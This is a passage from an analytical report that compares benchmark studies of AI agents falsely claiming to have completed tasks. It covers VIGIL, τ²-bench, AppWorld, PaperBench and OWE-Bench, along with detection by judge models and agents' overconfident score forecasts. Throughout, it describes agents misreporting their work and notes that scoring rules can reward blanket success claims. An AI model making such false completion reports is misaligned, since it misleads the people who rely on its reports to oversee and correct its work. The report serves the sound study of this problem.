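In seven families, the matching report for a completed task is "success". The exception is state verification, where the agent has nothing to change and must instead report an object's state, such as "closed". In this family, W is 1 if the object is in view at the end.

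Suppose the task is to open a fridge. An agent that opens it and reports success gets W = 1 and B = 1. If it opens the fridge and then wanders until its steps run out, it gets W = 1 and B = 0. If the fridge is still shut, both scores are 0, whether the agent reports success or failure. VIGIL's matching rule accepts "fail" as a correct report in that case, but B also requires W = 1.

The gap W − B therefore counts only runs where the agent reached the goal and then reported wrongly or not at all. It leaves out every run where the agent claimed success without reaching the goal. The table shows how much this matters for five of the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined most closely.

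| Runs out of 1,000 | Goal reached (W) | Goal reached and report matches (B) | Goal reached, no report | False "success" reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 577 | 564 | 4 | 225 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 404 | 371 | 17 | 353 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 399 | 174 | 201 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 292 | 247 | 4 | 302 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 252 | 211 | 15 | 650 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 have small gaps, of 1.3 and 4.1 percentage points, but Claude falsely reported success in 65% of its runs. Its gap is small because it reached the goal in only a quarter of runs and nearly always reported something. The gap can even be zero on hard tasks, as it was for GPT-5.4, which reached the goal in only two of the 125 obstacle tasks and reported both correctly.

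The paper's main comparison is between Doubao-Seed-1.8, a closed model, and InternVL3.5-38B, an open one. They reached the goal almost equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of runs, but their B scores are 37.1% and 17.4%. Most of this difference comes from the 201 runs in which InternVL reached the goal and never reported it. It mostly kept moving around the home instead.

False completion claims can't explain any of this 19.7-point difference, although *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controlling software agents, attributes it partly to them. A false claim in a run that missed the goal leaves both W and B at 0. Penalising false claims would favour InternVL, since Doubao made seven times as many. With the penalty of λ = 1 from the previous section, Doubao would score 371 − 353 = 18 and InternVL 174 − 49 = 125.

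InternVL's failure to report is partly due to the tasks. More than a third of its gap (79 of 225 runs) comes from tasks that only require clicking on a named object. InternVL reached the goal in 99 of the 125 runs of these tasks but got credit for 20. A correct click changes nothing in the home, so the agent can't confirm it from later pictures.

The standard instructions don't seem to fully explain this. They warn that "an attempted action is not enough" to report success, but when Chen and colleagues removed that warning and a similar one, InternVL got credit for only 21 of these runs. Across all families, when InternVL did report correctly, it usually did so within a step or two of reaching the goal.

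### The bounds against real counts

VIGIL records what each agent reported, so its counts can be used to test how informative the bounds from the previous section are. Here the success rate is B.

| Runs out of 1,000 | InternVL3.5-38B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs (B) | 174 | 247 | 211 |
| Possible false claims, from the success rate alone | 0 to 826 | 0 to 753 | 0 to 789 |
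| Possible false claims, if the log shows who ended each run | 0 to 109 | 0 to 648 | 0 to 712 |
| False "success" reports in the log | 49 | 302 | 650 |
| These as a share of failed runs | 6% | 40% | 82% |

We can again learn almost nothing about false completion claims from the success rate alone. Recording what ended each run helps a great deal with InternVL, because it ended only 109 of its 826 failed runs itself.

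The same information barely separates GPT-5.4 from Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5.4 ended 648 of its failed runs and Claude ended 712, yet Claude made more than twice as many false "success" reports. Publishing W as well as B would tighten the limits slightly, because a "success" report is false only if the agent missed the goal. The three models ended 85, 607 and 686 runs without reaching the goal.

Part of the difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude is that GPT-5.4 admitted failure more often. The paper doesn't list honest failure reports, but subtraction gives an estimate. GPT-5.4 reported in 895 runs. Of these reports, 247 earned credit and 540 were what the paper calls "false reports", which leaves about 108 honest failure reports. The same calculation gives about 13 for Claude and about 6 for Gemini, which has the highest B. GPT-5.4 therefore admitted failure about eight times as often as Claude,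 but those reports earned no credit under B.

### "False reports" and false claims of success

The paper's "false report" rate covers any reported status that doesn't match, including a wrong answer about whether a lamp is on, so it is broader than the count of false "success" reports. GPT-5.4 made false reports in 540 runs (54.0%) and falsely reported "success" in 302.

A report can be counted as false even when its answer is right. In one state-verification task, a closed microwave was in view from the start. Claude turned away from it, moved forward and reported "closed". This was correct, but VIGIL counted a false report because the microwave was no longer in view. Another model, RoboBrain2.5-4B, kept the object in view in 94.4% of its runs in this task family, but scored zero because it never used labels such as "open" and "closed".

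Of GPT-5.4's other 238 false reports, at least 188 came in runs where the agent had missed the goal and should have reported "fail". Besides "success", the published matching rule counts only the statuses "on", "off", "open" and "closed" as false in such runs.

Suppose the agent has to open a fridge but leaves it shut. Reporting "open" would be a false completion claim in different words, while reporting "closed" would in effect admit failure. VIGIL treats both as false reports, and the published counts don't separate them, so GPT-5.4 could have made anywhere from 302 to nearly 500 false completion claims.

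GPT-5.4 may also have lost some successes because of this choice of words. In the task family where agents approach an object and operate it, the model reached the goal in 13 runs but got credit for only one. In the whole benchmark, it reached the goal without giving a report only four times, so it must have reported something other than "success" in at least eight of the 12 uncredited runs. For example, it may have opened the fridge and reported "open".

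### What if every report said "success"?

Chen and colleagues also recalculated B as if every run had ended with a report of "success", including runs that had ended without a report. They kept the agents' actions and the final state of each home unchanged.

InternVL's B rose from 17.4% to 29.1%, because the change gave it credit for goals it had reached without reporting them. Qwen3-VL-32B gained 10 points, and the other eight models lost points. GPT-5.4 fell from 24.7% to 17.6%, and Claude from 21.1% to 16.0%. The paper takes these two falls as confirmation that the models' problem is mismatched reports rather than missing ones.

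But the falls come entirely from the state verification family, where "success" is never the right answer. GPT-5.4 lost all 90 of its successes there and gained 19 in the other seven families, while Claude lost 57 and gained 6. In those seven families, always reporting success could not lower any model's score, because a "success" report earns credit whenever the agent has reached the goal and is not penalized when it hasn't.

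B therefore has the incentive problem described in the previous section. Training an agent to maximize B could teach it to end every unfinished task with a false claim of success, although an agent that reports success before its last step loses the chance to finish the task.

### Claims made with no progress

VIGIL estimates progress at each step on a scale from 0 to 1, using measures such as the agent's distance from the target and the state of the relevant objects. Across the ten models, 65% to 88% of false "success" reports came when estimated progress was exactly zero. For Claude the share was 88%, or about 570 runs.

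An agent with zero progress had generally got no closer to the target and changed nothing relevant when it claimed to have finished. The clicking tasks can be an exception. Their goal is to hit the right object, so an agent that does something useful by clicking just beside it may still score zero.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have misjudged what it saw, or it may have used "success" as a standard way to end a run, whatever the evidence. VIGIL can't distinguish between them, because both produce the same report.

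Tests where models only watch a robot give some support to the first explanation. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) had 13 systems based on vision-language models judge 2,197 robot attempts. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 (chance is 0.5), and the models leaned towards predicting success when the evidence was ambiguous. They had no run to end, so they can't have been predicting success as a way to end one.

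On the other hand, in the robot tests by Bai and colleagues, the agents' final images usually contained enough evidence for them to avoid the false claim. Both explanations may be true, in different runs.

### Does better feedback repair the reports?

Another possibility is that agents report badly because they get stuck and use up their steps. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave the agents two extra signals after each action, neither of which showed whether the task was done. One showed whether the object was too far away to operate, and the other showed whether something had blocked the agent's path.

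W rose for nine of the ten models, by up to 13.9 points. Reporting improved less consistently. B rose by 12 to 13 points for four models, but by at most 3 points for the other six. The broader "false report" rate fell for six models and rose for four. InternVL's blocked moves fell from about 12 per run to 7, but it still ran out of steps without reporting in about two thirds of its runs.

Chen and colleagues conclude that improving what an agent does isn't enough to fix its reports. InternVL is good evidence for this because it had already reached the goal in 225 runs and only needed to report correctly. The other models with small gains in B are weaker evidence because their W rose by at most 4.5 points, so they had few new successes to report. For one of them, Qwen3-VL-32B, B rose slightly more than W.

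Claude's reporting may have improved more than B indicates. With the extra signals, its false reports fell by 23 points, while B rose by only 0.9. Chen and colleagues suggest that the signals suppressed premature claims without replacing them with correct reports. But runs that reached the step limit with no report rose by only 8.5 points. The remaining 13.6 points must be honest failure reports or runs that ended after too many invalid actions. If most were honest failure reports, Claude's reporting improved a great deal in a way that B doesn't measure.

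A higher W doesn't show that reporting improved, because the two can change separately. *EmbodiExp* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 250 of VIGIL's episodes to test a way for agents to reuse experience from earlier tasks, which raised W from 31.6% to 40.8%. The paper, which shares several authors with VIGIL, didn't publish B, so it isn't known whether the agents also became better at reporting when they had finished.

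### How far do these results carry?

VIGIL's runs all used one simulator, AI2-THOR, so the rates may not hold for physical robots, let alone for agents that issue refunds or write code.

The results for open models are fairly stable. Chen and colleagues ran 20 open models a second time, and for 19 of them, B stayed within 1 point of the two-run average. Removing the two warnings about false success changed overall B by at most 4.8 points. Results within a single family could change much more. Without the warnings, Qwen3-VL-4B's B in state verification fell from 47.2% to 20.0%. Neither check included GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4, the two models with the most striking false claims, so their figures rest on one run with one set of instructions.

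Chen and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a report may also provoke some of the false claims that VIGIL counts. An agent that has run out of ideas has to choose a status or keep acting until the harness ends the run. It can choose "fail", but most of the models whose results allow an estimate almost never did.

Newer models have replaced the ones in VIGIL, and they seem to make different mistakes. In the robot-arm tests by Lyu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra admitted failure in 14 of its 20 failed attempts, whereas GPT-5.4 did so in roughly 108 of its 753 failed attempts in VIGIL. The tasks and harnesses differ too much for this comparison to measure progress, and some newer models still make many false claims. On the same robot-arm tasks, Gemini 3.6 Flash made an explicit claim in 37 attempts and falsely claimed success in 19 of them.

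Some of the newest models may also be slow to recognise that they have finished. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had customer-service agents in τ²-bench end every message with a tag for the current stage of the task. While a task was under way, GPT-6 Astra's tags were always right. Once the task was complete, only 48.1% were right, and the rest named an earlier stage. (These figures ignore extra formatting around the tags, which a strict reading would have rejected.)

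Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 showed the same pattern less strongly. Some of these errors may come from disagreement about what counts as complete, because some tasks end when the agent hands the customer to a human with the problem still unsolved.

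## How often do failed runs end with a claim of success?

VIGIL's agents had to submit a report, and the benchmark scored it. Most software and office benchmarks score only the result, but many also keep the agent's last message or a status field. Several research groups have used these records to count false completion claims. Their figures range from 3% to over 75% of failures, and much of that spread comes from what each group chose to count.

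### Reading the last message

Advani took 9,876 runs by eight models from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The verifier had passed 8,146 of the runs and failed 1,730.

Advani sorted the failures by searching the agent's final message for phrases from two lists. The first contains phrases that usually announce a result, such as "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set". The second contains those that usually admit a problem or hand the customer to a human, such as "I cannot". A failed run counts as "false success" if its message matches only the first list, as "honest failure" if it matches only the second, and as ambiguous if it matches both or neither.

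| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous | False success as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | about 11% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 0.4% |

(The paper's text gives 48% for retail. The last column is calculated from the others.)

The phrase lists are crude. "Your refund request has been declined" would count as false success because it contains "has been". So would a true report of a refund from an agent that forgot the customer also wanted a new delivery address. "Shall I proceed?" counts as honest failure, even if the simulated customer hung up too soon. Still, a human check of 200 labels against the full runs confirmed 92 of 100 false successes and 91 of 100 honest failures, so such errors seem fairly uncommon, although the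 check left out the ambiguous runs.

The rate of false success also varied widely between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 30–35% for two Claude models and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasons at length before it answers, but Advani read its reasoning and found that the model mostly explained why the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

### Why is telecom so different?

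In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the database, but in telecom the simulated customer can also act on the system and see the result. If the agent wrongly says the phone is fixed, the customer may tell it otherwise, and the agent can then keep working or hand the customer to a human. A handoff counts as an honest failure, which would help explain the 79%.

The difference between the airline and telecom figures is probably real, though the phrase lists could exaggerate it. The lists suit refunds and bookings better than repairs, and a false message such as "your data is working again" matches neither list. But even if every ambiguous telecom run contained a false claim, the telecom share would rise only to 21%, less than half the airline figure.

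Its cause is less certain. Telecom is the only one of the three domains where the customer has this power, but its tasks also involve troubleshooting a device instead of changing an order. Advani found only 15 false successes in telecom, and presents the effect of an independent check as a hypothesis.

### Reading a status field

The status field in AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday apps, removes the need to interpret messages. Advani examined 8,190 published runs by four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. The runs used four agent designs, which handled the status field very differently.

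| Agent design | Wrote "success" | Wrote "fail" | Wrote nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| react | 1,503 | 0 | 837 |
| plan_exec | 1,099 | 0 | 1,241 |
| full_code_refl | 1,224 | 293 | 823 |
| ipfuncall | 790 | 161 | 219 |

Advani's 75.8% false success rate excludes all runs with no status. It also excludes the first two designs, because if an agent never writes "fail", we can't tell whether it thought it had succeeded.

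These exclusions make sense for measuring how often agents are wrong when they give a verdict on a failed run, but not for measuring the share of all AppWorld failures that carry a false claim. The two remaining designs account for 1,042 of the runs with no status. If those runs all failed, as seems likely, the share of these designs' failures that carry a false claim drops from 76% to 49%.

In the same two designs, agents wrote "success" in the status field 2,014 times, and 71% of those entries were false. Software that relied on the field would also read the 2,602 "success" entries from the excluded designs, and Advani doesn't report how many of those were false.

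False claims made up a larger share of these failures on easy tasks (88%) than on the hardest ones (70%). On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure, so the agents making false claims may have stopped too soon. On hard tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made more calls than those that admitted failure (51 compared with 34).

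The share of failed runs that ended with a claim of success also varied by app: it was 94.5% for Spotify tasks and 65.2% for Amazon tasks. Advani attributes the difference to failures being easier to notice when a task requires a definite change, such as placing an order or making a payment, than when the agent mostly looks things up.

### Can another model find the false claims?

Companies often have a second language model read an agent's runs and judge whether the agent completed each task. If this worked, nobody would need a verifier to catch false claims. Advani tested five such judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on a sample of about 300 τ²-bench runs.

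The measure was AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. With five prompts per judge, the best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it couldn't see the agent's closing message. GPT-4o scored 0.49 on the full conversation.

Advani thinks confident language misleads the judges. They rated failed runs with phrases like "has been processed" as much more likely to be complete than failed runs in which the agent reported a problem. Sonnet's score rose from 0.58 to 0.64 when Advani removed the closing message, which fits this explanation. But 0.64 is still poor, so the closing message can't be the whole problem.

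Missing information may also be part of the explanation. If the agent exchanges the wrong item, every tool call can succeed and the conversation can look normal. Advani gave three judges the full task specification and concluded that they "do not lack information, they fail to use it". This is a bit too strong. The paper compares Sonnet's score with the specification (0.63) to its score without the closing message (0.64), but the prompt with the specification included the closing message. The like-for-like baseline is 0.58, Sonnet's score with the closing message but no specification, so the specification did help Sonnet somewhat. It helped GPT-4o a little and Llama 3.3 not at all.

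The judges' results on AppWorld, where the best score was 0.54, are much weaker evidence. All 200 runs in that test had failed, and the agent had claimed success in half of them and admitted failure in the other half. Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, so the right answer was "no" every time. A perfect judge would have had no reason to rate one group as more suspicious than the other, and would have scored about 0.5.

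A much simpler program did better on τ²-bench. Advani trained it on labelled runs to spot false successes from words and pairs of words. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, against 13% for the best judge. Half its flags were false alarms, though. It also did much worse when trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, because it had learned how false claims are worded in one domain rather than how to check them.

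These problems are not a serious obstacle for a benchmark. The judges struggled to tell whether a task had failed, but a benchmark's verifier already decides that. Only the agent's claim still has to be classified, and language models are better at that. When GPT-5 sorted failed runs into false success, honest failure and ambiguous, it agreed with the human labels in 83.5% of cases. The phrase lists agreed with them in 91.5%.

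### Stopping early without claiming success

Counting early stops in place of completion claims can be misleading when a benchmark hasn't kept the claims. Vasudevan and colleagues counted both in BABA-Bench, the benchmark of patient-advocacy cases, and comparing the two counts shows the problem.

They ran 14 models three times on each of 47 cases, for 1,974 runs. In 1,053 of these, the agent didn't reach all the required outcomes. In 744 of those failed runs, it called the finish tool with required work still unfinished. Another 219 hit the limit of 150 actions, and the other 90 ended some other way, possibly at a separate limit of 300 model responses. In 3% of the early finishes, the agent hadn't carried out a single operation. In the rest, it had started the work and stopped partway.

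Two reviewers then read each run's final summary without knowing the model, the case or the grade. They found 717 summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete, and 233 of these claims (32%) were false. The false claims came from about 12% of all runs and 22% of incomplete ones. Counting every early finish as a false claim would have raised the second figure to 71%.

The two reviewers' agreement on these labels was modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 (0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement). Other reviewers settled the disagreements, which should have made the labels more reliable. But another 34% of summaries mixed finished and unfinished work, and Vasudevan and colleagues didn't count these as claims of success. A summary that says the walker is ordered and the paperwork is "in progress" could reasonably be labeled either way, so a slightly different rule might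 change the total a good deal.

Claude Opus 5 had the most reliable claims, with 88% of them true, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the least reliable, with 30%. This doesn't show that Opus is better at judging its own work, because it also succeeded more often. Opus reached all the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs, so 81.6% of its claims would have been true even if it had claimed completion every time. Haiku reached them all in only 13.5% of its runs. A claim of completion therefore raises the chance that the case is complete from 13.5% to 30% for Haiku, but only from 81.6% to 88% for Opus.

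*NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses only early stops as evidence of false completion claims. The researchers gave agents a long written specification and an empty folder, and asked them to build a complete Python library. They tested each result with the original library's test suite, which the agents couldn't see. They defined "early termination" as calling the finish tool in fewer than 100 turns, and described it as overconfidence. They also counted runs in which the agent never called finish, because it ran out of time or stopped to wait for a reply from a user who didn't exist.

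The table converts their percentages into tasks and adds two rows that follow from them.

| Tasks out of 104 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called finish before 100 turns | 0 | 14 | 51 |
| Never called finish | 2 | 88 | 48 |
| Called finish at any point | 102 | 16 | 56 |
| Passed every test | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Called finish with at least one test failing | at least 97 | at least 15 | at least 55 |

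By the 100-turn rule, Claude Sonnet 4 never stopped early, but it called finish on 102 tasks and fully passed only five. Its libraries passed 37% of their tests on average, so the failures weren't mostly near misses. If calling finish counts as a completion claim, Sonnet 4 made the most false claims of the three models.

The rule mainly flags models that take few turns. Sonnet 4 averaged 181 turns per task, compared with 78 for GPT-5 and 70 for Qwen3-Thinking. The rule would count an agent as overconfident if it correctly finished a small library in 80 turns, but not if it gave up on a broken library after 150 turns and claimed the work was done.

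GPT-5 has few false finishes for a different reason. On most tasks it stopped with a question about whether to continue, for example after setting up the folder structure. This lowered its score severely, but such a question isn't a false claim of success.

### When the agent has checked its work

An agent may also have good reason to think it has finished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a typical case, in which an agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong place, because the pull request it was supposed to update was tracking a branch in someone else's copy of the repository.

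Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, tried to separate such cases from claims with nothing behind them. They had converted more than 80 benchmarks to run in a common harness, and wanted to know why GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on the hardest tasks. Their scheme divides what this report calls false completion claims among several labels:

- "False Success Claim", if the agent's own check looked good and it declared the task done
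- "Hidden-Test Regression", if tests supplied with the task passed but the verifier's hidden tests failed
- "Unverified Claim", if the agent declared the task done without a real check
- "Silent Deliverable", if it treated the task as done but had produced nothing

The first label is narrower than its name suggests. It also excludes an agent that declared success even though its own check failed, which is arguably the worst kind of false claim. None of the other three labels clearly covers that case.

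Shi and colleagues don't report how often the label "False Success Claim" applied. People could apply it fairly consistently, but the language model that labelled all 6,028 runs didn't agree with them well enough (kappa was below 0.5). Shi and colleagues therefore combined the label with five others, including those for timeouts and badly formatted output. The combined category covers 16.7% to 24.3% of runs, depending on the model and harness.

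The true rate of false claims could be higher than that range, because the pool excludes Hidden-Test Regression (4.9% to 10.0% of runs) and Silent Deliverable (1.4% to 7.3%). The labelling model was also limited to three labels per run, so it might have recorded a bug in the code and left out the agent's claim that the code worked.

### When researchers make the task go wrong

Two other studies deliberately created the conditions for false claims. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered web tasks so that things went wrong along the way. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to return an item to an online shop. The altered site displayed a forged confirmation, and the agent falsely declared the task finished at step 5 without checking the order's status.

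Four of the six agents that worked from text ended nearly every run with the completion action, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. The other two, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used it in only about 65% of runs. Of those runs, 55% and 58% had failed, which is close to the rate for the best of the other four. Because they used the action less often, only about 36% and 38% of all their runs ended in a false completion signal.

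*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) looked at what models write after a tool fails. On average, six models falsely reported success in 22.8% of their responses. In scenarios that forced a choice of answer, three of the models did so 85% of the time, while in neutral scenarios the rate was close to zero. The scenarios also involved different tasks, so prompt wording may not be the only reason for the difference.

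### What each study counts

| Study | What counts as a false claim | Share of what? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, τ²-bench | Final message with success phrases and no failure phrases | Failed runs | 45% airline, 47% retail, 3% telecom |
| Advani, AppWorld | Status of "success" | Failed runs with a status, in two of four agent designs | 75.8% |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | Summary that reviewers read as a clear claim | Clear completion claims | 32% |
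| Ding and colleagues | Calling finish before 100 turns (a proxy) | All tasks | 0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 49% for Qwen3-Thinking |
| Shi and colleagues | Declaring success after the agent's own check looked good | Runs on hard tasks | Not published separately |
| *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* | Completion action in a failed run | Runs ended by that action, on altered websites | 54% to 94% |
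| *Failure-Transparent Agents* | Reporting success after a tool failure | Responses | 22.8% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable because they don't all have the same denominator. AppWorld's 75.8% is the share of failed runs that ended with a claim of success, while BABA-Bench's 32% is the share of success claims that were false. AppWorld's figure on that second measure is 71%. The choice of denominator can also make similar results look different. False claims made up about 11% of all runs in τ²-bench's retail tasks and 12% in BABA-Bench, but 47% of failures in τ²-bench's retail tasks and 22% in BABA-Bench, because BABA-Bench's agents failed much more often.

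Using one denominator for all the rates would help, but it wouldn't make the studies comparable. BABA-Bench doesn't count a mixed summary as a claim of success, while an AppWorld agent with a mixed assessment of its work must still write "success" or "fail", or leave the field empty. The AppWorld models are also years older than Claude Opus 5, and an agent shown forged confirmations has a harder task than one using a website whose confirmations are accurate.

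Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons across studies. GPT-5.2's 13% and Qwen3-Max-Thinking's 79% come from the same benchmark and phrase lists, and differences in writing style alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

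## What do fixed budgets reveal, and what do they hide?

A benchmark designer can rule out early stops by setting a fixed budget and giving the agent no stop action. The verifier grades whatever exists when the budget runs out, so a low score can't be due to the agent quitting too soon.

But an agent that can't end its own run also never reaches a point where it declares the work finished. In benchmarks where agents can stop, the number of failed runs that an agent ended itself is an upper limit on its false completion claims. Under a fixed budget, that number is zero for every agent, however honest it is.

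Suppose the refund agent has to use all 30 steps. If it issues the refund at step 6, it could spend the other 24 rereading the order or introduce an error. Fixed budgets therefore suit open-ended work better than refunds, because open-ended work can nearly always be improved.

### PaperBench with and without a stop action

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on replicating 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each agent wrote its own code and a script to run it. After the attempt, the researchers ran the script on a fresh machine, and a language model graded the result against a rubric that the agent hadn't seen. The score is the weighted share of the rubric's requirements that the agent met.

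In the main set-up, BasicAgent, a run lasted until the model ended it or 12 hours had passed. Models in early trials ended their runs very quickly, so the researchers presented the submit tool as an "end task" tool and told the models to keep working until time ran out. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet still often stopped early.

The models gave different reasons for stopping. Some wrote that they had replicated the whole paper, and others that they had met a problem they couldn't solve. Starace and colleagues add in an appendix that most of the time, models wrote that they had been asked for only a partial replication. This had some basis, since the models were told to replicate as much of the paper as possible and warned that there might not be time for everything. But they were also told not to stop before reproducing all the core contributions.

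An agent could therefore use the same tool call to claim completion, honestly report failure, or claim to have completed a smaller task than the one assigned. The paper doesn't count how often each occurred.

Starace and colleagues built a second version, IterativeAgent, without the tool. At every turn, the harness prompted the model to take only the next step. If the model wrote a message without using a tool, the harness sent a message telling it to carry on because it had plenty of time.

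| Model | BasicAgent (can stop) | IterativeAgent (can't stop) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% | +11.2 |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% | +5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% | −4.9 |

o1's early stops may not account for all of the 11.2 points, because the prompts changed along with the tool. IterativeAgent's system prompt added the "next step" instruction and left out a reminder to check that the reproduction script worked.

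Claude's result suggests that such changes matter. Claude rarely finished early, so removing the tool could do little to help it, yet its score fell by almost 5 points. Starace and colleagues think the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better. They suspect that Claude could beat o1's 24.4% with the BasicAgent prompts and only the ability to stop removed. They didn't test that version, so it's unclear how much of o1's gain came from removing the tool.

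A fixed budget can help show whether an agent failed because it stopped early. The rubric has separate requirements for writing the right code, running it successfully and matching the paper's results. With IterativeAgent, o1's score for writing code rose from 19.5% to 43.3%, but its score for running code went from 5.7% to 4.5%, and its score for matching results stayed at zero. Stopping early therefore can't explain why o1 matched none of the results, because it also matched none with the full 12 hours.

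More time didn't help much either. Tripling the budget to 36 hours raised o1's overall score only to 26.0%. In snapshots from the longer runs on four papers, its score mostly levelled off after the first hour.

Even without a stop action, an agent can still make a written claim about its work. With IterativeAgent, the instructions required every submission to include a README describing what the agent had achieved. Someone could compare that description with the graded results, although the benchmark's score doesn't measure whether it was accurate. An agent might also write its README in the second hour and never update it, so the file might not show what the agent believed at the end.

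### A deadline without a pass mark

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Mercor, sets a time limit of 4 to 18 hours on each of its 26 engineering tasks but lets agents stop early. The tasks include designing an electric aircraft, speeding up a database and working out where a series of earthquakes began. Fourteen models attempted each task eight times, for a total of 2,912 trials.

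The tasks have no pass mark. A score of 0% means the work is no better than the starting solution, and 100% is an estimate of the best attainable result. Agents can test their work on some provided cases, but their score depends on hidden ones.

Agents ended 91% of trials themselves by making a final submission, and in 59% of all trials they had more than a tenth of their time left. Only 7% of trials reached the limit without a submission. GPT-6 Astra used 95% of its time on average, and Inkling, the weakest model, used 8%.

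Inkling scored 1.1% but stopped after using only 8% of its time, so its score doesn't show what it would have achieved with the rest. Lack of time is unlikely to be the main reason for its low score, though, since GPT-6 Astra scored 8.1% with less than 1% of the normal time limit.

That last figure comes from an experiment in which Cole and colleagues ran six models with limits from 1/128 of the normal time up to the full amount. The table shows four of them.

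| Model | Time used at 1/128 of the limit | Time used at 1/8 | Time used at the full limit | Score at 1/8 | Score at the full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 106% | 100% | 95% | 27.6% | 44.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 88% | 85% | 86% | 22.1% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60% | 70% | 75% | 14.4% | 41.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92% | 74% | 56% | 6.6% | 12.4% |

(A run could slightly exceed its limit because the harness checked the time only between turns.)

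GPT-6 Astra used almost all of its time at every limit. The two Claude models stopped earlier, but each used a fairly steady share of its time. Fable 5.2 used 82–88% across a 128-fold range of limits, and Opus 5.5 used 60–75%. An agent that stopped only when its work met some standard wouldn't behave like this, because a longer deadline wouldn't change when it met that standard.

Cole and colleagues changed only the time limit and what they told Opus about it. On the aircraft task, Opus scored 14.3 points higher with eight hours than with four, although no run reached its limit and 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. On a storm-surge forecasting task, the gain was 7.1 points. By contrast, GLM-5.3 worked on the aircraft task for about 1.6 hours and scored about the same whether it had eight hours or sixteen.

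The logs help explain why Opus stopped. On four of the five tasks that Cole and colleagues examined, it stopped when it had too little time left to make and fully check another change. On the aircraft task, it usually stopped 15 to 20 minutes after using the last of its twelve test flights, often with hours to spare, because it could no longer test improvements properly. Neither reason is a claim that the work was good enough. A rule like NL2Repo-Bench's, which counts an early finish as overconfidence, would misclassify these stops.

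The models' ranking also depends on the time limit. GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the normal time. The two were roughly level at a quarter, and Fable 5.2 was 10 points ahead at the full limit. A fixed-budget benchmark would have the same problem, because the choice of budget would partly determine which model ranked first. Cole and colleagues recommend publishing the time used next to each score.

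### A forecast in place of a claim

When a task has a continuous score and no pass mark, the claim "the aircraft design is finished" is neither true nor false, so a score of 49% can't show that the agent was wrong to make it. If the agent had predicted a score of 70%, it would have been wrong by 21 points. A forecast therefore gives evaluators a claim they can check against the verifier's score.

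Cole and colleagues collected forecasts on 21 of their tasks. After each run, the same model read the instructions and the log, then predicted the score on the hidden cases in a single response, without tools. It gave a median and an 80% interval, which should contain the true score four times out of five. The researchers told the model in the prompt that the hidden cases might differ from the provided ones and asked it to name the main risk, which should have made the forecasts more cautious.

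All 14 models still overestimated their scores, by 21 points on average. The error ranged from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 for Gemini 4 Argon. The true score fell within the models' intervals in only 55% of runs and below them in 44%, so the models were almost never too pessimistic.

Much of the 21-point error came from expecting the hidden cases to resemble the provided ones. The finished work scored about 18 points lower on hidden cases than on provided ones, but the models expected a drop of only 5.5 points. That difference accounts for about 12 points of the error. By subtraction, the other 9 or so came from overestimating the scores on the provided cases, which the agents could often have measured.

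An agent that reports "92% on the cases I was given" may be honest even if its work fails on other cases. Its false belief appears only when someone asks how its work will do on cases it hasn't seen.

The models overestimated how well nearly all of their attempts would do, but their forecasts still gave some indication of which attempts were better. When Cole and colleagues used the forecasts to choose among a model's eight attempts at a task, they got 41% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought. Choosing by the measured score on the provided cases got 50%.

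The 21-point error may not apply to ordinary engineering work. Cole and colleagues rejected tasks that leading models did well on during development, and kept 26 of the roughly 400 that had passed automated checks. A model whose forecasts were right on average across engineering tasks would still be too optimistic on tasks chosen because models struggle with them.

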